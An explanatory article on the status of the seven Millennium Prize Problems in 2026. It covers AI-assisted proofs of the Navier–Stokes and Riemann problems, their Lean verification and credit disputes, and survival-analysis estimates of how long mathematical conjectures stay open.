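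The last two problems come from physics. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether, under the equations of fluid flow, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time. The Yang–Mills problem is to build a mathematically rigorous version of the quantum theory behind the forces inside atoms, and to prove that its lightest particle has a positive mass.

### The rules and Perelman's proof

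A solution must answer the question in the institute's official problem description. According to MathWorld, it must also appear in a qualifying outlet, win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, and have been in print for at least two years before the institute will consider it.

Under the acceptance rule, the institute does not have to refute every claim. In 2021 Indian newspapers reported that Kumar Eswaran, who taught at a college in Hyderabad, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to The Hindu's *'Riemann Hypothesis' remains open, clarifies math institute*, Martin Bridson, the institute's president, replied that as far as he was concerned it remained open. He advised reporters to ask why leading journals and specialists had not accepted the proof.

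Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is the only solution that has gone through the whole process. He used Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982. Ricci flow starts with any way of measuring distances in a space and gradually changes those distances, evening out the curvature much as temperature evens out in a piece of metal. A round three-dimensional sphere of initial radius r shrinks under the flow. After time t the square of its radius is r² − 4t, so it vanishes at t = r²/4.

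An irregular space may develop thin necks that pinch off before the whole space has become round. Perelman proved that these pinches take only a few forms, so one can cut the space at each neck, cap the ends and let the flow continue. He also showed that any finite stretch of time needs only finitely many cuts. If every loop in the original space can shrink to a point, all the pieces disappear in finite time, and each must be a sphere. Undoing the cuts joins these spheres into a single sphere.

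Perelman posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the argument in full, and their accounts appeared in print from 2006. The institute announced the award in 2010. A two-year waiting period counted from his last paper would have ended in 2005, and most of the delay came from the time others needed to check and publish the details. Perelman refused the award, saying that Hamilton had contributed as much as he had.

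### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, rules out compression. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, and it can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller swirls. The friction term, νΔu, spreads that motion out again. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a rougher kind of solution exists for all time, but he could not show that it stays smooth (Hindustan Times, *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*).

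A fluid's speed can grow without bound while its energy stays finite. If a swirl of width ℓ spins at a speed proportional to 1/ℓ, its energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, or ℓ⁻² × ℓ³ = ℓ. As the swirl shrinks, its speed goes to infinity while its energy goes to zero.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem, which contains four statements. In A and B, smooth motion always continues when no outside force acts, either in unlimited space (A) or in a fluid that repeats periodically (B). In C and D, motion can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. A proof of any one of the four qualifies for the prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). A and C would both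 be true if motion in unlimited space could break down only when an outside force acted.

The problem would be trivial if the force did not have to be smooth. One could write down any incompressible flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. Usually that force becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the infinite terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

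Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the 2026 results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Their approach adds infinitely many layers of motion, each smaller than the last. On Mathstodon, Tao (2026) explained that the existing flow amplifies each new layer exponentially until the layer dominates and can amplify the next. The new layers barely disturb the old ones.

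Every layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, the waves in the sum cos(4x)/2 + cos(16x)/4 + cos(64x)/8 + … are all smooth, but the sum has no slope at any point. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a rough force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

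OpenAI took that step for the Navier–Stokes equations, as it describes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September the company heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. It gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown for the Euler equations without any force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result.

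A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the work began. OpenAI's researchers collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others. The company's model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Company representatives said at a press conference that a customer would have paid $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

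In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand while its speed grows without limit. OpenAI says this establishes both C and D. It published the paper and the Lean code on 8 September, and said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #210* (2026).

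Some mathematicians considered the force a loophole, but Fefferman told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His view matters more than most because he wrote the criterion and could have left forces out of C and D. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled", and called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried".

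On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its paper. Hansen thinks the code does establish a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Because of the mismatch, the Lean check gives no assurance about the paper's proof, which could be wrong even if the code solves the problem.

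### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on related equations for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took part in a personal capacity. In August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had chosen the route to the full Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's agents later took, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was following it.

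When the rumours spread, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that the work was not an Anthropic project. On 6 September, OpenAI told him about its own proof. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck offered him authorship of a joint paper that would leave Alpöge out. Buckmaster refused, and published his results and an account of the dispute late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

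He also raised the possibility that OpenAI's models had benefited from the drafts he and Alpöge kept in Codex. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first.

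Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that the precedent matters more than the details. If a company can hear of an academic's progress and spend millions of dollars to finish first, mathematicians have a reason to keep unfinished work secret. This doesn't affect whether the problem is solved, but it affects the prize, because the institute also has to decide who deserves credit, and that decision could involve Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa too.

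### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force, both in open space and in a periodic box. This result would also prove statements C and D, which permit a force but do not require one, and it would refute A and B, which OpenAI's proof leaves open.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that the proof follows a route specialists had expected to work. The route is to find a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, so does 2u(2x, 4t), which is the same flow at half the size, twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. A flow that keeps turning into such a copy of itself goes through infinitely many stages in a finite time, because 1 + 1/4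 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow of this kind and then used error bounds to show that an exact one exists nearby. The same principle works for √2. The square of 1.41 is 0.0119 less than 2, and x² has a slope of 2.82 at x = 1.41, so the exact root should be about 0.0119/2.82 ≈ 0.004 away. For a fluid, the approximation is a whole flow instead of one number, and a computer has to check that the error is small enough.

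When the paper appeared, the authors had published only a cryptographic hash of the data for that flow, a short string that will let others confirm later that the released file is the original. They had not released their check of the numerical errors either. The Lean code runs to about 600,000 lines but assumes that a suitable approximate flow exists, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). It therefore confirms only that the breakdown follows if the flow exists. The rest of the claim depends on numbers that outsiders could not yet inspect.

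Tao also wrote that the paper still needed work to become a properly written proof. But for the claim about the Euler equations without a force, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published a human-readable proof on the same day, together with a Lean version.

### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note. He wrote that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of the Langlands programme, a network of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

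Few people expected a proof so soon. In October, Tao suggested that humans and AI might find one by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. That month OpenAI announced a partial result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the line of numbers with real part 1. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called Alpöge's result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

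Lean checks every step of a proof, but not whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library, Mathlib, worked with other Lean users to check Alpöge's proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

They first confirmed that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Its version is only a few lines long: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. They could reach a verdict on 17 million lines so quickly because this is the part that people have to read closely.

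Next they checked that people other than Alpöge could run the code. Dozens of volunteers compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. The library contains 175,187 modules, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

The volunteers then checked that the code proves Mathlib's statement, since a file could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to a much easier claim. They wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

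Finally, several programs checked the exported proof, including Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each step, and independent checkers written in other programming languages. A single bug is unlikely to affect all of them. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. The export contains no executable code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

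The communities expressed full confidence in the proof because of these checks. Some news reports published on the following days still called it unverified, but the statement of 21 November had already made them out of date. *Гипотеза Римана* reported on 22 November that a repeat of the check with Lean's own kernel was still running. The repeat matters little because other programs had already accepted the entire export.

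The statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis, the one the prize is for. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Before the communities published their checks, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%. He told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times. Bridson said the announcement was "of historic significance" and expected that understanding the proof would take time.

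Before computers could check proofs, a reader had to follow an argument to be convinced by it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that with the proof checker Lean, people can now know that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why. Mathematicians took years to be convinced by the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and by then they understood it.

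*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it. On the same day as Alpöge, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had released an incomplete proof, the result of almost 12 years of work without AI, which Conrad considered credible. A finished version could still be valuable because it might explain the result, whereas the Lean code only certifies that it is correct.

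Whether "solved" should require understanding depends on what the count is for. If it measures which questions have known answers, the Riemann hypothesis counts as solved. Mathematicians have accepted proofs before that no person could check by hand, such as Thomas Hales's work on sphere packing, though people understood the strategy of that proof and left only the calculations to the computer. If the count measures how much mathematicians have learned, the Riemann hypothesis is still mostly open. The Clay institute's announcement on Navier–Stokes describes the problems as part of a struggle "to deepen our human understanding of mathematics", which suggests that the institute cares about more than the answers.

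The prize rules also pose a difficulty. The proof quickly gained general acceptance, but 17 million lines of code are not an ordinary publication. Even if the institute counted Alpöge's posting as a publication, it could not consider the proof before 20 November 2028. Bridson has said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not yet decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize.

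### Yang–Mills and the three other open problems

Yang–Mills is harder to state than the other six problems, which concern objects mathematicians have already defined, such as the zeta function or a system of equations. Solving it requires constructing a new object and proving that it qualifies as a quantum Yang–Mills theory.

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills created the original Yang–Mills theory in 1953 and 1954, and physicists built the Standard Model of particle physics on it (*AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса*, Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). The Standard Model's predictions agree very well with experiments, but the calculations rely on approximations. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem, ask for a version of the theory in four-dimensional space-time that satisfies precise axioms. For example, measurements must not affect each other if light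 could not travel between them. The theory must also be non-trivial, meaning that its particles interact. When Jaffe and Witten wrote the description, nobody knew of an interacting theory in four dimensions that satisfied reasonable axioms.

The other half of the problem is the mass gap. Without quantum effects, the theory's waves travel at the speed of light, which suggests particles without mass. In the quantum theory, however, every particle should have a mass of at least some fixed positive amount.

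On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. At OpenAI's request, the physicist David Gross and four colleagues, including Jaffe, examined the result. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. But they said of the accompanying 1,147-page proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published that manuscript later in November, after criticism of the secrecy.

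Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result doesn't solve even half the problem. The objection concerns the usual method of construction, which replaces space-time with an increasingly fine grid. A "compactness" argument shows that some selection of these grids approaches a limit, but establishes little about that limit. For example, some selections of terms from the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … approach 1, while others approach −1. Jaffe and Witten explicitly excluded this weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms".

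Woit says that OpenAI has produced exactly the excluded kind of proof. MathWorld, however, reports that Gross's group found a construction that satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard set of requirements for such theories. The dispute is therefore partly about whether satisfying the axioms is enough without the mass gap, and the official wording can be read either way. Nobody claims to have proved the mass gap. OpenAI's work builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten sees no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

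P versus NP is still open, though on the same day in October OpenAI announced a disproof of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that it takes exponential time to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, which is a standard NP problem. Proving it would have shown that P and NP differ, but disproving it doesn't show that they are equal, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still too slow for P. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps on a formula with n variables eventually takes more steps than any fixed power of n.

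MathWorld lists the Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures as open in general. OpenAI's agents worked on both in September before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reported no solution to either conjecture from that effort.

### How many of the seven are solved

The table lists the institute's labels for the problems on 23 November 2026, as recorded by MathWorld, alongside the problems' mathematical status. By then the institute had labelled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis "active". This label distinguishes them from the other open problems but doesn't mean the institute has recognised a solution.

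| Problem | Institute's label | Mathematical position |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Solved | Proved in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Active | Proof verified in Lean, not yet understood |
| Navier–Stokes | Active | Lean proof with a force; claim without a force incomplete |
| Yang–Mills | Unsolved | Existence disputed, mass gap open |
| P versus NP | Unsolved | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Unsolved | Open in general |
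| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Unsolved | Open in general |

The institute has still awarded a prize for only one of the seven problems. Counting the Riemann hypothesis as solved would bring the total to two, and adding Navier–Stokes would bring it to three. Half credit for the existence part of Yang–Mills would make it 3.5 of the seven (50%), but Woit's objection makes that the weakest of these figures.

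Two is the best-supported count of solved problems for now. The case for three is also good, because the official statement allows a force and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. But people have not verified that solution as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. If the missing data for the proof without a force appear and pass inspection, the case for three will no longer depend on OpenAI's proof.

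The pace has also been uneven. Perelman finished his proof three years after the list appeared, and no other solution was accepted in the 23 years before 2026. At the rate of about 0.3% a year estimated from Hilbert's list, we would expect about half a solution to seven problems in 26 years. The actual count is one to three, depending on the rule, and one or two of those came in a single autumn.

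## Statistical studies of how long conjectures take to resolve

The rate from Hilbert's list, about 0.3% a year, is based on only seven solved problems. Several researchers have looked for a better estimate by collecting the dates of many more conjectures, mostly from Wikipedia, and fitting a curve to them. They use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. A proof or disproof of a conjecture is treated like a patient's death in a medical study.

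### How survival analysis works

The survival curve S(t) is the share of conjectures still open t years after somebody posed them. It starts at 100% and can only fall. How steeply it falls, relative to its height, is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the same fraction of the open conjectures falls every year, and the curve is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

The half-life is the time by which half of the conjectures have been resolved. Setting exp(−λt) to ½ gives t = ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ, and the average wait is 1/λ. At 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years and the average wait is 100 years. At that rate, about 37% of conjectures are still open after a century and 14% after two. A constant hazard rate is "memoryless", meaning that a conjecture open for 200 years is exactly as likely to be resolved next year as one posed yesterday.

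Censoring makes the curve harder to estimate. Suppose three conjectures were solved after 10, 40 and 80 years, and two others are still open after 20 and 50 years. The solved ones took 43 years on average, which is probably too low an estimate for all five.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a curve showing the estimated share of conjectures still open at each age. The curve drops only when a conjecture is resolved. If n conjectures were still under observation at that age, it drops by 1/n of its height. At 10 years one of five is resolved, so the curve drops to 80%. The conjecture that has been open for 20 years then leaves the count without lowering the curve, since nobody knows what will happen to it. At 40 years one of the remaining three is resolved, so the curve drops by a third, to 53%. At 80 years the last one is resolved and the curve reaches zero.

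If the hazard rate is constant, the quicker method used for Hilbert's list also works. Three solutions in 200 problem-years give a rate of 1.5% a year and an average wait of 67 years.

### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

In New Scientist in December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. Readers objected that the sample included only solved problems. Another critic pointed out that the number of mathematicians and the quality of their tools had changed over the centuries, so old waiting times might not apply to new problems.

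Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to answer both objections. They took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and searched for the year each one was stated and the year it was solved, if it had been. They dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

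One curve shows how long the solved conjectures took to resolve, and another shows the ages of the open ones. If new conjectures appear at a steady rate and the hazard rate is constant, the two curves should be identical. Comparing them therefore uses the open conjectures as evidence about the solved ones.

But new conjectures do not appear at a steady pace. The number in the dataset grew by about 2% a year, which triples it every 55 years. World population grew by about 1.8% a year over a similar period, and Hisano and Sornette use it as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. This growth hides long waits, because a conjecture can only have waited 100 years if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago, when there were few. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waits and a is the growth rate, the distribution that shows up in the data is proportional to

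e^(−aτ) f(τ).

At 2% growth, the factor for a wait of 100 years is e⁻², or about 14%. The observed distribution has to fall by at least 2% a year, however slowly the true one falls.

The open conjectures broke this limit because too many of them were old. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the list was missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades, which never became famous enough to be recorded. When they removed every conjecture with a wait or age under 20 years, 42 solved and 80 open conjectures remained, and both curves lay on the 2% line, apart from the four longest waits.

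The match between the curves is evidence for a constant hazard rate, but the 2% is the growth rate of new conjectures, not the rate at which mathematicians solve them. To estimate the solution rate, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures that grew by 2% a year, gave each conjecture a random time to solution, and adjusted the distribution of those times until the results resembled the data. The constant rate that fit best was 1% a year.

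This figure is easy to reproduce by hand. In the simulation, the numbers of solved and open conjectures both grow by 2% a year. With 42 solved, that is 0.84 new solutions a year, or 1.05% of the 80 open conjectures. The same calculation on the full set of 60 solved and 84 open gives 1.4%. If the list had missed 40 old open conjectures, so that there were 120 open rather than 80, the 1.05% would fall to 0.7%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which conjectures Wikipedia's editors included.

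The shape of the curves fits less well. By the formula above, 2% growth and a 1% hazard rate should make both curves fall by 3% a year, but they lie on the 2% line. Gaps in the list could explain the difference. The number of solutions also grew by 3.5% a year, faster than the number of conjectures. With a constant hazard rate, the two would eventually grow at the same pace. Mathematicians may have become faster, or Wikipedia's editors may favour recent solutions.

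Hisano and Sornette doubt that their data support a meaningful conclusion, describing the process as "too much non-stationary, with too little data and constraints". Three other families of distributions fitted about as well as the constant rate, which they kept because it was the simplest. With their fitted parameters, a conjecture that has already been open for 150 years has a 37% chance of staying open for another century under the constant rate, but 54% under a lognormal distribution and 12% under an inverse Gaussian one.

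They still offered a best guess for P versus NP, a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. This equals 1 − exp(−0.01 × 53), the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years. By 2012, however, the problem had been open for 41 of those years, and in a memoryless model past years don't affect the chance of a future solution. The chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − exp(−0.01 × 12), or 11%. The problem is still open, which is compatible with either figure.

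### AI Impacts' survival curve

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) reports a Kaplan–Meier curve of how long they took to resolve. A constant-rate curve with a half-life of 117 years fits it closely. The project wanted a starting estimate of how long open theoretical problems in AI might take to resolve, to the extent that these resemble problems in mathematics.

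A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of ln 2/117, or 0.59% a year, and an average wait of 169 years. The page rounds the half-life to "about 100 years". Hisano and Sornette also give a figure of 100 years, but theirs is an average wait, which corresponds to a half-life of 69 years.

The end of the curve is unreliable. The conjecture with the longest wait in the data, 750 years, was solved, so the curve drops to zero there, as in the example with five conjectures. The fitting function uses logarithms and could not handle a zero, so AI Impacts left that point out. Using logarithms also gives the few conjectures that stayed open for centuries a lot of influence on the fitted rate.

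Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and very recent solutions are probably easier to remember. Both would make the hazard rate look too high. But especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the rate look too low.

This kind of bias can be large. Suppose that mathematicians posed 50 conjectures in 1800 and had solved 40 of them by 2020. With 20% still open after 220 years, the hazard rate is 0.73% a year. If everyone remembers the 40 solved ones but has forgotten half of the open ones, only 11% seem to be open and the estimated rate rises to 1.0%. That increase is most of the gap between the two studies' rates of 0.59% and 1%, so the gap is weak evidence about mathematics.

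### Does a conjecture's age matter?

Under a constant hazard rate, a conjecture's age does not affect how much longer it is likely to stay open. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton 2019), a blog post by Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, compares this with a different way of reasoning. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the time remaining is between a third of its present age and three times that age. There is a 75% chance that it will last at least another third of its present age.

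For a conjecture that is 87 years old, the age argument and a 1% chance of being resolved each year both give about a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years. The two approaches diverge for older conjectures. One that has been open for 300 years has a 75% chance of lasting another century by the age argument, but only a 37% chance at 1% a year.

Lipton also tries a rate of 2% a year, taken from the line through Hisano and Sornette's trimmed data, and finds a much larger conflict. A century-old conjecture would have a 67% chance of lasting another 50 years by the age argument, but only 36% at 2% a year. However, 2% is the growth rate of new conjectures. At the fitted rate of 1%, the chance is 61%, which removes most of the conflict at that age.

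The age argument has its own weakness, since people rarely learn of a conjecture at a random moment in the time it stays open. Lipton heard of P versus NP within months of its formulation in 1971. If that had been a random moment, the problem would almost certainly have been solved long ago.

Both approaches can be partly right if conjectures differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a hazard rate of 3% a year and the other half 0.1%, so the average is initially 1.55%. After a century, only 5% of the easier half but 90% of the harder half are still open, and the average hazard rate among the remaining conjectures has dropped to 0.25%. The longer a conjecture stays open, the more likely it is to belong to the harder half, even though its own hazard rate stays constant.

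Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same answer as the age argument. It starts from complete ignorance about p, the chance that somebody solves the conjecture in a given year, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the conjecture has stayed open for n years, the chance that it stays open for another k is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance that somebody resolves it within k years is therefore k/(n + k + 1). The rule works badly for new conjectures. It gives a conjecture posed today a 50% chance of falling within a year, because it treats p = 0.9 as no less plausible than p = 0.01.

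The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the rule to Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022. His dataset, NunoSempere (2022), *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, contains estimated dates for the conjectures and probabilities that mathematicians will solve them by 2027 and by 2032. The rule is easy to apply to two problems that have since fallen:

| Conjecture | Age in 2022 | Chance by 2027 | Chance by 2032 | What happened |
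|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 163 | 3.0% | 5.7% | Computer-checked proof, November 2026 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 83 | 5.6% | 10.6% | Counterexample, July 2026 |

If the two were independent, the chance that both would be solved by 2027 was about 1 in 600. It would be unfair to judge the rule by this figure, because nobody would have picked out these two conjectures in 2022. If a list has 200 conjectures with a 5% chance each, about ten should be solved, even though each was unlikely to be. The proper test is to add up the probabilities for the whole list and compare the sum with the number solved by the deadline, which has not yet passed.

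That comparison will also need a rule for when to count a proof. A judge who accepts the computer check of the Riemann proof would count it for 2027, but one who waits for the Clay institute's decision could count it only for 2032, because the institute cannot consider the proof before November 2028.

### Expected and actual numbers of solutions

A memoryless model is easy to test on the three lists because it doesn't matter how old each problem was when it was listed. At a solution rate of λ per year, a list of N problems should have N(1 − exp(−λT)) solutions after T years. The table gives this number for AI Impacts' rate, Hisano and Sornette's fitted rate and the 2% that Lipton used.

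| List | Years | At 0.59% | At 1% | At 2% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (23) | 126 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 21.1 | 7 to 10 on strict counts, 12 to 18 on lenient ones |
| Smale (18) | 28 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 3 in June 2026, 5 now, 7 with unconfirmed claims |
| Millennium (7) | 26 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1 by the institute's count, 2 or 3 mathematically |

The fitted rate of 1% a year fits Smale's list and the Millennium problems well, but it fits Hilbert's list badly. At that rate, each of Hilbert's problems would have a 72% chance of being solved within 126 years. The probability of seven or fewer solutions would then be about 1 in 20,000, and the probability of ten or fewer, using MacTutor's strict count of ten, would be 0.4%. The lower rate of 0.59% fits better, but it still gives only a 3% chance of seven or fewer.

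The lenient counts of 17 or 18 match the 1% rate well, but probably for the wrong reason. Wikipedia's list consists mostly of conjectures, which are statements that are either true or false. Many of Hilbert's entries are not like that, and for only nine of them could a reader in 1900 have recognised a complete answer. Those nine (1, 3, 7, 10, 13, 14, 17, 19 and 21) are the fairer comparison. Here is how they compare with a rate of 1%, using the Simons Foundation's statuses:

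| Years after 1900 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at 1% a year | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Resolved | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The agreement is close. For the other 14 problems, the model predicts ten solutions, but the foundation counts only one, problem 18. So the rate fitted to conjectures fails on Hilbert's list mainly because most of the problems on it aren't conjectures.

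Nine problems are few, however, and counting the 1957 answers to problems 13 and 19 would raise the total from six to eight.

The good fit for the two newer lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any result would have fitted. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that between two and seven of Smale's problems are solved within 28 years, and every count in the table lies in that range. For the Millennium problems, the chance of at most three solutions is 95%. Two solutions out of seven are compatible with any hazard rate from about 0.14% to 4.8% a year, a more than 30-fold range. This calculation treats the problems as independent, and the links between them widen the range further.

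### The lists at equal age

Hilbert's list is a century older than the others, so it is fairer to compare them with how much of it had been solved when it was their current age.

| Age | Hilbert's list | Newer list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 1 of 23 (4%) in 1926 | Millennium: 1 of 7 (14%) in June 2026, 2 of 7 (29%) in December |
| 28 years | 2 of 23 (9%) in 1928 | Smale: 3 of 18 (17%) in June 2026, 5 of 18 (28%) in December |

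The counts for Hilbert's list reflect which problems are considered solved today. A count made in 1926 would also have listed problem 21 as solved, because mathematicians still accepted Josip Plemelj's flawed solution.

Both newer lists are ahead of Hilbert's, but chance could produce gaps of this size. If three solved problems were picked at random from Hilbert's 23 and the seven Millennium problems combined, at least two would be Millennium problems 13% of the time. The same calculation with Smale's list gives a gap as large as the real one 12% of the time. With the June figures, these chances were 42% and 38%.

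Part of the gap also comes from how the problems are worded. Two of Hilbert's nine precise problems (22%) had been resolved by 1928. Three of Smale's 16 yes-or-no questions (19%) had been resolved by June 2026, and five (31%) by December. So until last summer, precise questions on the two lists had been resolved at about the same pace.

### Why a burst of solutions breaks the model

A constant-rate model assumes that an open problem's probability of being solved stays the same from year to year, and that solving one problem doesn't make another more likely to be solved. Even then, solutions sometimes cluster by chance, so the results of 2026 need to be compared with the clustering this model predicts.

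TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* reports that people solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, and that AI models will have solved two in three months if the proofs are confirmed. If each of six open problems had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of two solutions in a given three months would be about 1 in 11,000. But the chance of two solutions within any three-month period since 2000 would be about 2%.

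On Smale's list, the two accepted results of 2026 came four months apart. If each open problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of two solutions within five months at some point in 28 years is about one in four, so this pair is no evidence of a change. Evidence of a change therefore depends on the claims on problems 9 and 15, which still need checking. If they hold up too, there will have been four solutions in five months, and the chance of that at the same rate is about 1 in 6,000.

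The way these four solutions were found is better evidence, because they all came from AI systems or from mathematicians working with them. A new tool that works on many problems violates both assumptions, because it raises the hazard rate for several problems together. Before July 2026, Smale's list had three solutions in 439 problem-years, or 0.68% a year. The two accepted results since then bring the average to 1.1% a year. If the tools have changed the rate, this average is too high for the years before them and too low for the years after.

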